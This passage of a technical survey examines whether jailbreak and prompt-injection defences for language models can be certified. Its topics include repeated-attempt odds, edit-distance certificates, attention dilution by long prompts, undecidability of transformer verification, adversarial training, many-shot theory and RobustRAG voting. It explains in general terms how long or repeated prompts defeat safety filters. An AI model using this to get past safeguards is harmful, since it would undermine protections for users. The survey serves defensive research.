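| 500 | 99.3% | 39% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 63% |

To keep the chance of any success in 500 attempts below 1%, the failure rate would have to be at most about 1 in 50,000. Certifying that at 95% confidence takes about 150,000 sampled prompts without a failure. Five hundred attempts is few for an automated attack. Robey and colleagues report that GCG makes about 256,000 queries by default to produce one suffix, although an attacker can run these on a private copy of an open model.

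SmoothLLM has the same weakness because it scrambles the prompt differently each time. If it stops a particular attack with 95% probability, an attacker who submits the same prompt 14 times has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once.

Long conversations also give an attacker repeated chances. If each turn has at least a 99% chance of being safe, whatever happened earlier, multiplying the probabilities guarantees only a 37% chance that 100 turns are all safe. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) obtains a bound about twice as high by modelling how conversations move between different modes. After 500 turns, the simple bound is 0.7%, so doubling it would help much less.

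Real attempts are rarely independent, which can help the defender. Jawad and colleagues tested this with 30 attacks and up to 100 reworded or disguised variants of each. Their filter with a 10% limit, this time based on GPT-4o-mini, missed 2% of attacks in the ordinary test. If the variants had been independent attempts with the same miss rate, 87% of the attacks would have got through at least once. At most two of the 30 (7%) did. This filter was also very strict, blocking 42% of harmless texts.

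The variants in this test came from a fixed list, so the attacker learned nothing from earlier attempts. A real attacker can keep revising the prompts that came closest to working. If the filter always gives the same label to the same text, an attacker who finds one prompt that gets past it can reuse that prompt every time, however low the certified failure rate is.

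## Can the network itself be verified for inputs of every length?

The methods described so far run a filter or model on altered or sampled prompts and derive guarantees from the results. Direct verification uses the network's weights to calculate limits on its output over all the inputs an attacker could produce.

The usual technique, interval bound propagation, gives each input number a range instead of a single value and carries the ranges through the network. If x₁ lies between 0 and 1, and x₂ between 0 and 3, then 2x₁ − x₂ lies between −3 and 2. If the next step replaces negative values with zero, the range becomes 0 to 2. At the end, if the lowest possible score for "harmful" is above the highest possible score for "safe", no input within the ranges can change the label.

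A network for text first turns each token or character into a list of numbers, so the range at each position has to cover everything the attacker may put there. In *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out that this technique needs a fixed number of positions, which excludes insertions and deletions. They also point out that if the attacker may put any character anywhere, the ranges cover every sentence of that length, so the proof always fails. Most earlier work, including work on transformers (the type of network behind most current language models), therefore allowed only substitutions from short lists of synonyms.

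Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2020), in *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*, introduced a language that lets users define the permitted changes to a text. Its rules insert, delete, substitute or swap parts of the text, for example to imitate spelling mistakes. Their follow-up, *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs* (2021), covers an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that this method handles only a small number of changes. Rules such as "duplicate a word" are also far from letting an attacker write thousands of tokens freely.

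### Dividing the margin by the effect of one edit

LipsLev, a method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues, gives robustness proofs for convolutional classifiers under edit distance, including insertions and deletions. Such a network slides a window of, say, ten characters along the text, calculates a list of numbers at each position, adds up the lists, and turns the total into a score for each class. An inserted character changes only the windows that contain it. The windows after it shift by one place, and this shift doesn't affect the total.

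One edit can therefore move the scores only so far. Write g for the margin, the score of the predicted class minus the score of another class. Each edit changes g by at most

G = ‖w − w′‖ · M(K₁) · … · M(Kₗ) · M(E).

M(E) limits how much one edit can change the characters' number lists, each M(K) limits how much a convolutional layer can amplify that change, and ‖w − w′‖ does the same for the final step, where w and w′ are the weights of the two classes. A bound of this kind is called a Lipschitz constant. After k edits the margin is still at least g − k·G, so the certified radius is

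r = ⌊ g / G ⌋,

taking the smallest value over all the other classes. With a margin of 2.6 and G = 1, the radius is 2. The calculation takes one run of the network and involves no sampling.

The table gives the results on AG-News, a collection of news items sorted by topic. Without any attack, the classifier was right 74.80% of the time.

| Share of news items classified correctly | 1 character edit | 2 character edits |
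|---|---|---|
| LipsLev proves it for every possible edit | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| Interval bounds prove it for every possible edit | 29.10% | not applicable |
| Trying every possible edit confirms it | 62.07% | too slow |
| The attack tried did not break it | 62.20% | 46.47% |

At distance 1, the classifier is robust on 62.07% of the items, but LipsLev can prove this for only 38.80% because its bound assumes that every layer amplifies the change as much as possible. LipsLev is much faster than trying every edit, taking about a hundredth of a second per item instead of 29 seconds.

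The networks are tiny, with a single convolutional layer, and the proofs require special training that keeps G at or below 1. On a set of short film reviews, ordinary training gave 86% to 89% accuracy but no proofs. With the constraint, accuracy fell to between 63% and 67%, compared with 55.7% for always guessing the more common label.

LipsLev's guaranteed margin falls linearly as the attack grows, whereas RS-Del's guaranteed vote share falls exponentially. But however good the bound is, an edit-distance certificate covers only short attacks, because an attacker can turn a text of m characters into any other text of at most m characters with at most m edits. "Explain how to forge a passport" has 31 characters, so 31 edits can turn it into "hello". If the filter labels "hello" safe, the certified radius for this request must be below 31 characters, while a many-shot prompt adds hundreds of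 thousands.

This limit comes from counting all edits alike. A verifier could instead separately bound how much an insertion can lower the harm score. If that bound is zero, the certificate covers any number of insertions, and the classifier is a monotone detector, a type that researchers built to detect malware.

LipsLev is difficult to extend to transformers for two reasons. Changing one character can change how the text divides into tokens, and transformers that read single characters instead of tokens perform poorly. Standard attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, also has no finite Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such methods, still describes LipsLev as a first step for language.

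### How added text dilutes attention

In an attention step, the network gives every token a score s and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token j = e^(s_j) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … ).

This conversion is called softmax. The output is the average of the tokens' number lists, using these weights. If all scores are equal, a 20-token request followed by 10,000 other tokens gets 20/10,020 of the weight, or about 0.2%.

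Scores are usually unequal, but they stay within limits. Let δ be the difference between the highest and the lowest score. For a request of L tokens and n added tokens, the request's share of the weight lies between

L / (L + n·e^δ) and L / (L + n·e^(−δ)).

The lower limit applies when the added tokens all have the highest score, and the upper limit when they all have the lowest. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves the corresponding bounds for a single token. It also reports measurements of δ in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average was 5.69 across the model's attention heads, the units that each calculate their own weights. The table uses this value and a 20-token request.

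| Added tokens | Lowest possible share | Share with equal scores | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07% | 17% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 0.0007% | 0.2% | 37% |
| 70,000 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000007% | 0.002% | 0.6% |

Veličković and colleagues conclude that with a fixed vocabulary, the weight on each token must approach zero as the text grows. In one of their experiments, a small network learned to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It put nearly all its weight on the right item in those sets, but the weight spread out in larger sets.

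A prompt may have to be very long before a head's attention to the request fades. The largest spread δ they measured in Gemma 2B was 14.78, and a head with that spread could keep half its weight on a 20-token request among 52 million other tokens. A long prompt therefore doesn't force a model to lose track of the request, and models with long context windows often find a short passage in a long text.

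A certificate, though, must assume the request gets the lowest possible share of the weight, because the attacker chooses the added tokens and can look for ones with high scores. If that share may be as low as 0.0007%, the head's output can be almost any average the added text can produce. Bounds on the next layer then have to allow for nearly everything, as they do when any character may appear at any position.

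Where the text is added also matters, because each token in a GPT-style model attends only to itself and to earlier tokens. Text added after a request doesn't change the calculations at the request's tokens, so only later positions are uncertain. A long prefix is harder to verify because text added before the request can change everything from the first attention step on.

Sparse attention replaces softmax with a function that can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the resulting weights can stay equally concentrated at any input length. Irrelevant text then no longer dilutes attention, but an attacker can still add tokens that score as high as the request.

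### What no general algorithm can decide

Better bounds might improve matters, but there are limits to what any verifier can do. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study transformers that read a text and output a classification, as a safety filter does. They ask whether an algorithm can take any such network T and determine if there is a text w with

T(w) = 1.

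Many verification questions have this form. Suppose T outputs 1 exactly when a prompt contains the passport request and a filter labels it safe. If no text makes T output 1, the filter is robust to any text added before or after the request.

They prove that the question is undecidable for one class of transformers, meaning no algorithm can answer it correctly for every network in the class, however long it runs. Networks in this class receive exact information about each token's position, and each attention step puts all its weight on the highest-scoring tokens ("hard attention").

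The proof uses a puzzle in which you must decide whether a set of tiles can fill a triangle of some size, starting and ending with given tiles and following rules about which tiles may lie side by side or above one another. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm solves this for every set of tiles. If a text lists the tiles row by row, a transformer of this class can look up each tile's neighbours and check the rules, so that it accepts the text exactly when the text describes a correct triangle. An algorithm that could decide whether any such transformer accepts at least one text would therefore also solve the puzzle. The result holds even if the number of bits in the calculations grows only logarithmically with the text's length.

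The paper left the question open for softmax attention. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) settled it by showing that no algorithm can decide, for every softmax network, whether the network accepts any text at all. This holds even for networks with only two attention layers and no information about positions. Such networks can count how often each token occurs and test whether the counts satisfy a polynomial equation, such as x² = 2y² + 1, and no algorithm can decide for every polynomial equation whether whole numbers solve it.

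Other designs have the same problem. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that satisfiability is undecidable for state space models, one of the main alternatives to transformers. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformers can carry out any computation if they write out intermediate steps before answering, so general questions about their answers are undecidable too.

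### When length or precision is bounded

All these results need texts of unlimited length and numbers of unlimited precision. With a bound on either, the question often becomes decidable but remains hard. Computer scientists grade such problems by how the work grows with the size of the problem:

- A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the proposed solution is a text, and the check is one run of the network.
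- co-NP contains the same questions with "yes" and "no" exchanged. "Is the filter safe on every prompt?" is of this kind, since one successful attack is enough to refute it.
- NEXPTIME is like NP, but the solution may be exponentially long and the check may take exponential time.
- EXPSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as everything in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time method for an NP-complete problem or proved that none exists. Problems that are complete for NEXPTIME or EXPSPACE provably have no such method.

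| What is bounded | Difficulty of finding an accepted text |
|---|---|
| Text length at most n, with n counting fully towards the problem's size | NP-complete |
| Text length at most n, with only the digits of n counting | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Bits per number, with position signals that repeat | in NEXPTIME |
| Bits per number, with any position signals | decidable and NEXPTIME-hard |
| Bits per number, with attention to exactly one token at a time | EXPSPACE-complete |

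The first four rows come from *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*. The first two describe the same task but measure the problem's size differently. A limit of 100,000 tokens adds 100,000 to the size in the first row but only 17, its number of binary digits, in the second. The same amount of work therefore looks much larger relative to the problem's size in the second row.

In the third row, the texts can have any length. The problem is still decidable because a network with limited precision can distinguish only finitely many situations. A very long accepted text must therefore contain a part whose removal wouldn't change the output. This means that if the network accepts at least one text, it accepts one below a certain length limit, so searching up to that limit is enough. But the limit is exponential in the size of the network, including its vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens,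 it could be a number with tens of thousands of digits.

The last row is from *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025), which constructs small transformers whose shortest accepted text has at least 2^(2^n) tokens, while the network's size grows only as a power of n. For n = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens. Testing such a network on shorter texts would never reveal that it accepts anything. These networks are artificial, but they show that a transformer's good behavior up to some moderate length does not guarantee good behavior at every length.

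### Real models are finite

A deployed model has a limited context window and stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so verification is possible in principle: run the model on every prompt that fits. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are

100,000ⁿ = 10^(5n)

prompts of length n. For four tokens that is 10²⁰, which would take about 3,200 years at a billion prompts per second. For 20 tokens it is 10¹⁰⁰, and for a window of 200,000 tokens it is a 1 followed by a million zeros.

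In *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, Feng and Stiller (2026) prove that certifying that no prompt up to a given length makes a model reveal protected information is co-NP-complete, if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A general shortcut is therefore unlikely. A leaking prompt is easy to check, but if every safe model had a short, easily checked proof of safety, NP and co-NP would be the same class, which most computer scientists doubt.

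They also ran complete checks on a small scale. They planted secrets in two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, trained the models to refuse to reveal them, and tried all 4,096 prompts that fit a fixed pattern. In 30 of 48 cases, at least one prompt extracted the secret. A random sample of 256 prompts would have missed every leak in about 41% of those cases.

Running the prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time changed the verdict in one of the 48 cases. The order of calculations on a graphics processor can affect rounding, and a slightly different number can change the next word. A proof about the network's equations therefore doesn't automatically apply to the program on the server. To apply there, it has to cover the program's actual arithmetic, including any variation in the order of operations.

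### Proofs for one particular network

Undecidability means that no algorithm can answer correctly for every network in a class. A proof for one particular network may still be possible, especially if its designers made it easy to verify.

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) verify programs written in C-RASP, a simple programming language that captures much of what transformers can learn. No algorithm can decide, for every C-RASP program, whether it accepts at least one input. Yet on 15 of 18 benchmarks, their tool proved that newly found programs were equivalent to given ones for inputs of every length, taking 10 to 91 seconds per benchmark.

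One program checks whether brackets match. It counts opening brackets, closing brackets and violations, which are positions where more brackets have closed than opened. It accepts only if there are no violations. Each new symbol adds 0 or 1 to the number of violations, so after one violation no continuation can make the program accept. By induction, checking this single step covers inputs of every length. A filter needs the same property, so that no added text can switch off its alarm. But these programs handle small artificial alphabets, not English, and Jiang, Hague and colleagues leave robustness to edits for future work.

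Feng and Stiller identify a type of transformer for which finding the worst prompt takes only polynomial time. It may combine nearby tokens within short windows, but only one attention head, at the very end, looks at the whole text. In the simplest case, without windows or position signals, the harm score is

β + (b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + …) / (b₁ + b₂ + …),

where β is a constant, and b and v are an attention weight before normalization and a value for each token. Since the b's are positive, the score is above zero exactly when

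b₁(β + v₁) + b₂(β + v₂) + … > 0.

Each token now makes a separate contribution, so the attacker does best by repeating the token with the most negative contribution. If a request contributes 12 in total and this token contributes −0.5, the attacker needs 24 copies to stop the filter from flagging the request. Verification is exact here, and it shows that the filter fails against long attacks. A filter avoids this only if no token has a negative contribution, which makes the filter monotone.

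With two attention layers that look at the whole text, the contributions depend on one another, and the problem is co-NP-complete again.

A GPT-style filter gives a better guarantee if its last step computes a harm score at every token and raises an alarm when any score exceeds a threshold. Each score depends only on that token and earlier ones, so text added after the request can't cancel an alarm the request has already triggered, however long that text is. A single run gives the scores for all the shortened copies that erase-and-check would examine for suffixes.

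To cover prefixes as well, the designers could let each token attend only to itself and the seven before it, and use only relative positions. With four such layers, a score depends on at most 1 + 4 × 7 = 29 tokens. If a stretch of 29 tokens inside the request triggers the alarm, no text before or after the request can prevent it, however long that text is. The passport request has only six tokens, which is too short for this guarantee because every score may also depend on the attacker's text. The filter would miss any request whose harmful meaning depends on passages more than 29 tokens apart.

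## Does robustness to short attacks extend to long ones?

A proof like that needs a network designed for it. Ordinary language models get their resistance to jailbreaks from training. In adversarial training, a developer searches for attacks that work on the model and trains it to refuse them, mixing in ordinary conversations so that it stays useful. The search takes much more time and memory for long attacks, so it would help if training on short ones also protected the model against long ones.

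Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, argue that training on short adversarial suffixes is enough to defend against longer ones. They claim that a model only needs training on suffixes of length proportional to √M to resist suffixes of length M. They support this with a theorem about a very simple network and experiments on real models.

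### The square-root result

The network in the theorem is a transformer with a single attention layer and no softmax, and its task is linear regression. Each prompt contains N examples, each a list x of d numbers with a label y, and then a new x whose label the network has to predict. The labels in a prompt all follow the same rule, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . The weights w are different in every prompt, so the network has to infer them from the examples.

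The attacker adds M more examples after the first N and may shift each added x by a distance of up to ε, leaving its label as it was. These misleading examples play the part of the adversarial suffix. If the network trains against M_train of them and then faces M_test, its average error under the worst attack is at most

O(d) + O(d²/N) + O(N² · M_test² / M_train⁴),

where O(…) means "at most a constant times". The first term remains however many examples there are. The second comes from having only N examples to infer the rule from, and it shrinks as N grows. The third is the effect of the attack. It depends on the two attack lengths only through the ratio √M_test / M_train, so it stays level if M_train grows in proportion to √M_test.

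The square root of 100,000 is about 316, so if the assumptions and constants carried over to language models, training on suffixes on the order of 316 tokens would be enough to defend against a 100,000-token attack. This would save a lot of training time. Training Vicuna-7B took 10.2 hours with 5-token suffixes and 20.4 hours with 50-token suffixes. At that rate of increase, training would take about 80 hours with 316-token suffixes and more than two and a half years with 100,000-token suffixes.

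### Why 316 tokens would not be enough

Setting M_train = √M_test keeps the third term level but not small, since the term then equals a constant times N². Keeping it below a fixed value requires M_train to be of order √(N · M_test). The theorem also assumes that the attack is no longer than a constant multiple of the original prompt, so N is at least proportional to M_test. The training attacks therefore have to grow in proportion to the test attacks.

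A numerical example shows how much this matters. Take d = 100 independent inputs with variance 1, ε = 10, and N = M_test = 100,000. Before simplification, Fu and colleagues' bound is then approximately

2d · [(1 + s_test) / (1 + s_train)² + 1], with s = (d · M / (N + M))².

We can also estimate the error itself, because the worst attack on such a simple network is easy to find. The estimates below are not from the paper. The last column gives the size of the network's answers without an attack, relative to the correct answers.

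| Training suffix length | Bound on the error | Estimated error under attack | Size of answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 100% |
| 316 | 414,000 | 66,000 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 128,000 | 21,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 270 | 98 | 1.2% |
| 100,000 | 200 | 51 | 0.04% |

Training at 316 reduces the error by less than a fifth. Training at 10,000 or more works, but only because the network learns to give answers close to zero whatever the prompt contains. A network that always answers zero has an error of 50 in this example, whatever the attack.

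The assumption about length also excludes many-shot prompts. A prefix of 70,000 tokens is about 2,000 times as long as the longest request in AdvBench. The unsimplified bound, however, holds for attacks of any length. It levels off because the network averages over all its examples and no example can shift by more than ε. In the table's setting, s_test is 2,500 and could never exceed 10,000.

That limit on each example is essential. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work by Usman Anwar and others, which found that an attacker who can change an example without limit needs to change only one to succeed. A language model also doesn't simply average its examples, so there is no reason to expect its errors to level off in the same way. The theorem bounds an average over random regression problems, so it doesn't guarantee robustness for any single prompt or for a deployed system.

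### Experiments with up to 120 tokens

The experiments are more encouraging. Fu and colleagues trained five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Vicuna, Mistral, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5) on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens. They then attacked the models with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens, using GCG and four other methods. They used a strict test, sampling ten answers to each of 100 harmful requests and counting the attack as successful if any answer was harmful.

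They report that training on 20-token suffixes reduced the success rate by at least 30% in every setting, but they don't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative reduction. Where they give the raw rates, the drop is much larger. The table shows GCG's success rates, in percent, on a 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna that they tested separately.

| Training | 5-token attack | 20 | 60 | 120 |
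|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| 5-token suffixes | 11 | 30 | 55 | 68 |
| 20-token suffixes | 12 | 11 | 6 | 7 |

Resistance extended to suffixes longer than those used in training, and the attack length that models could resist grew faster than the training length. When the training suffixes had length 20, attacks six times as long succeeded in 7% of cases, while at training length 5, attacks only four times as long succeeded in 30%. This fits a square-root rule better than proportionality. Across the five main models, GCG's success rate also correlated with √M_test / M_train, with coefficients above 0.7. For the other attack methods, the correlation was often weak or absent, in some cases because training had already brought success rates close to zero.

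Training on 20-token suffixes had mixed results against attacks that don't use a suffix. It stopped DeepInception, a fixed role-play prompt, from working on either model tested. PAIR, which keeps rewording the request, still succeeded in 42% of cases on Vicuna-7B, down from 84%, and in 25% on Qwen2.5, down from 71%. Longer training suffixes didn't help further, and at 50 tokens PAIR's success rate on Vicuna rose back to 55%.

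These attacks are all much shorter than a many-shot prompt. When Anil and colleagues trained on short many-shot prompts, adding examples to longer prompts still made them more effective, at almost the same rate as before.

Developers can also reduce the computation needed for adversarial training by perturbing the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, instead of searching for tokens. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives a first theoretical account of why this protects against attacks made of real tokens.

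### A theorem that long enough prompts always work

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) reaches the opposite conclusion about length. It proves that, under certain assumptions, for any behaviour the model has not completely lost, there is a prompt that elicits it.

They treat the model's probability distribution over texts, P, as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

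P = λ·P₋ + (1 − λ)·P₊.

The weight λ is the initial share of the bad part, and safety training makes it small. A prompt s changes the balance. After the model has read s, the odds in favour of the bad part are

λ/(1 − λ) · P₋(s)/P₊(s).

If the prompt is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊, the second fraction is large and can outweigh a tiny λ. Wolf and colleagues assume that each further sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of this fraction by more than β on average. The odds then grow exponentially with the number of sentences. They score the behaviour of a sentence from −1 to 1, and show that the expected score of the model's next sentence comes within ε of the bad part's own level after

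(1/β) · (log(1/λ) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences. With λ at one in a billion, ε = 0.1 and β = 5, that is about five sentences. Making the bad part another billion times rarer adds only about four more.

The usual protections make attackers write longer prompts but don't stop the attack. Sampling n answers and keeping the best adds log(n)/β sentences to the attack, or 1.4 for a thousand answers with β = 5. Protective instructions at the start of the prompt lengthen the attack roughly in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the attacker also has to write more because the model's refusals count as evidence for the good part. Wolf and colleagues point out that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a well-aligned model, but a limit of a few sentences would make the model useless for most work.

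They tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B, a safety-trained model. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to misbehave and used its sentences as the prompt. Their fitted values predicted a switch after about three sentences, close to what they observed. The behaviours were mild, such as disagreeableness. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, whereas a useful answer to a harmful request is usually longer.

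### How many examples are enough

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, apply a similar mixture to example dialogues. They assume that earlier dialogues change only the balance between the two parts, never how either part answers. They also assume that the bad part's preferred answer to a harmful request is always more than e^Δ times as likely under the bad part as under the good one. Then

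k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

harmful examples are enough to bring the model's expected harmfulness within ε of the bad part's. For λ at one in a million, ε = 0.1 and Δ = 2, nine examples suffice.

The same theorem has a version for defenders, who can put examples of refusals in the prompt. This version replaces ln(1/λ) with ln(1/(1 − λ)), which is almost zero for a safety-trained model, so two examples are enough with the same values. But this calculation assumes that nobody has attacked the model yet. In the mixture, each refusal cancels only about as much evidence as one harmful example provides, and an attacker with a long context window can add hundreds of harmful examples.

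Nine is far fewer than the dozens or hundreds of examples that many-shot attacks have needed in practice. One explanation is that later examples add less evidence than earlier ones. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, build this into the formula, in line with the measured power law. After N examples, the log-odds of the unwanted behaviour are

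b + g · N^s,

where b is negative and reflects the starting odds, g measures the strength of the examples, and s is between 0 and 1. The behaviour becomes more likely than not at

N* = (−b/g)^(1/s).

With b = −20 and g = 2, the switch comes after 10 examples if s = 1, after 100 if s = 0.5 and after 10,000 if s = 0.25. As with the power law, the required number of examples grows quickly but stays finite.

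Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using yes-or-no questions about traits such as narcissism and up to 128 examples. They also steered the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, which shifts b up or down. The correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.97. A defender could use steering to postpone the switch, but under the formula a fixed shift in b can't prevent it.

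Safety training seems to act on the initial probability of a behaviour. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. The tuning lowered the initial probability of harmful behaviours, but enough examples in the prompt still brought them back. In small models trained on artificial data, light fine-tuning also changed mostly the initial probabilities, while heavier fine-tuning suppressed the unwanted patterns themselves. Arora and colleagues don't conclude that language models reason in a Bayesian way, since other curves fit the data equally well.

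Longer attacks can be more effective even against a toy network. *Polynomial Regression as a Task for Understanding In-context Learning* (2024) describes a small transformer trained to keep its numerical answers below a ceiling. The more examples above the ceiling its prompt contained, the more often its answers exceeded the ceiling.

### Objections to the mixture

Any distribution can be written as a mixture of two others, so the equation for P is a very weak assumption by itself. The strong assumptions are that P₋ behaves badly after every prompt and that text drawn from it looks less and less like text from P₊ as it gets longer.

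Training can make the second condition false. Ackerman and Panickssery, for example, trained a model on long series of harmful dialogues that end in a refusal. After such training, the well-behaved part includes texts that begin with harmful dialogues but end in a refusal. A many-shot prompt is then no longer strong evidence for the bad part, because both parts contain such prompts. Wolf and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't apply, though this alone doesn't prove that the model is safe at greater lengths.

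Recent experiments also suggest that the number of harmful examples is too crude a measure of an attack's strength. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) mixes harmful examples with harmless ones in which the assistant also complies. The harmless examples made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B less likely to answer a final harmful request, had no significant effect on OLMo-3.1-32B, and made GPT-OSS-20B slightly more likely to answer. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that, in susceptible models, harmful answers on a narrow subject led to misbehaviour on others when the prompt presented the answers as behaviour to continue rather than as material to consult. A theory can allow for this by weighting each example differently, but the length an attack needs then depends on the model and the wording, so no general count is possible.

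Two other impossibility results rest on different assumptions. *Mission Impossible* (2024) assumes that an attacker can shift the distribution of the model's answers towards harmful ones, and proves that a jailbreak is likely to exist unless the model starts out extremely safe. The result depends on the size of that shift rather than on the length of the prompt.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) relies on a property of analytic functions, which are very smooth. If two of them agree throughout a small region, they agree everywhere in the connected region around it. A network made of such functions therefore can't match one ideal exactly on harmful inputs and a different ideal exactly on harmless ones. But an exact match isn't necessary, and the proof doesn't settle whether a network could come close enough to both ideals to be safe and useful.

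### Whether the evidence ever runs out

In the mixture theory, a long enough attack is certain to work only if the total evidence from the examples can grow without limit. Wolf and colleagues note that their assumption can be relaxed to let the evidence per sentence shrink towards zero as a power law. The total then grows without limit only if the evidence shrinks slowly enough, as it does when the nth example adds evidence in proportion to 1/√n. If the nth example instead adds 2/n², the total never exceeds 3.3, and no number of examples can multiply the odds of bad behaviour by more than about 27. A model with a small enough λ would then resist prompts of any length.

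Proving that a real model's robustness to short attacks extends to long ones would require a limit on the total influence of all possible prompts. Curves fitted to 128 examples can't establish that limit, because a total that levels off and one that grows very slowly can look the same over that range.

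## Can a guarantee count documents or restrict actions instead of counting tokens?

Software around the model can limit the influence of attack text if the attacker writes only part of what the model reads and the software knows where each part came from. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds web pages or other documents, and the model uses them to answer the user's question. Agents read emails and files that other people wrote. In both cases, the attacker is a third party who plants false statements or instructions in these texts. Security researchers call planted instructions prompt injection.

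Defences that rely on the model or a detector to resist planted instructions can weaken as the context grows. *LongPIBench* (2026) puts the same attack into a scientific paper and varies how much of the paper the model reads. Extending the context from the abstract to the full paper added only harmless text, but it raised the attack success rate from 13% to 45% against the defence PromptLocate, and from 0% to 78% against MetaSecAlign 8B, a model trained to ignore instructions in documents.

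### One vote per document

RobustRAG, the method in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, has the model answer the question separately from each retrieved passage and then combines the answers. The idea comes from defences against tampered training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) trains separate classifiers on separate parts of the data and lets them vote, so one poisoned example can affect only one vote.

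Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the search returns ten documents. Eight lead the model to answer "Canberra", one leads to "Sydney", and one doesn't help, so the model abstains. If the attacker adds six documents that all lead to "Sydney", the vote is 8 to 7 and Canberra still wins. A seventh would produce a tie. If the attacker instead replaces documents, each replacement can take a vote from Canberra and give it to Sydney. After three replacements the vote is 5 to 4, and after four Canberra loses. With a votes for the winner and b for the runner-up, the winner survives h hostile documents as long as

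h < a − b if the attacker adds them, and

2h < a − b if the attacker replaces existing ones.

Many systems always read the same number of passages, so adding one pushes out the lowest-ranked passage. RobustRAG's certificates for "injection" assume this. In the example, the answer then stays Canberra with up to three hostile documents added, or up to four if the "Sydney" document is among the four lowest-ranked.

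This calculation does not depend on the number of tokens. A hostile document with a thousand example dialogues can control the answer generated from it, but the model does not see that document when it generates answers from the other nine.

Length can still matter if the system splits long pages into passages and gives each passage a vote. An attacker's hundred-page document could then fill all ten places. To prevent this, the system has to give each source one vote, but an attacker who controls several websites still gets several votes. RobustRAG protects only the answering stage and relies on the search engine to keep the number of hostile results small.

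### Combining answers in free text

Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions. For other questions, the model may word the same answer in many ways, so RobustRAG has two further methods.

The first method extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. The model then writes a final answer from the frequent keywords alone, without seeing the passages. Suppose nine harmless passages all produce an answer, the attacker controls a tenth passage, and a keyword must appear in at least two answers. Keywords in two or more harmless answers always remain, and keywords in none of them can't get in, so the attacker can only decide whether to keep those in exactly one. The certification procedure tries every combination of these keywords and checks whether the final answer is correct each time. If there are more than about 15 of them, it stops without certifying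 anything.

The second method combines the answers as the model writes. At each step, the model predicts the next token from each passage alone, and the method adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. One passage can contribute at most 1 to any token's total, so h hostile passages can narrow the top token's lead by at most h. If the lead is too small, the method can use the token the model would have chosen without any documents.

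The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly using Llama 2 (7B) and ten passages per question. For biographies, it shows a quality score out of 100 that GPT-3.5 assigned.

| Task and method | No defence, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | Certified against one hostile passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice news questions, voting | 79 | 78 | 69 |
| Short answers about the news, keywords | 61 | 64 | 34 |
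| Short answers to search queries, keywords | 57 | 56 | 31 |
| Short answers to search queries, token probabilities | 57 | 53 | 36 |
| Biographies, keywords | 72 | 62 | 46 |

A certified accuracy of 34% means that for 34% of the questions, the answer is correct whatever the attacker writes in the hostile passage. The procedure starts from clean passages and a known correct answer, so it measures a system's robustness on a test set but can't certify the answer to a new question. The tests were small, with 100 questions per dataset and 50 biographies.

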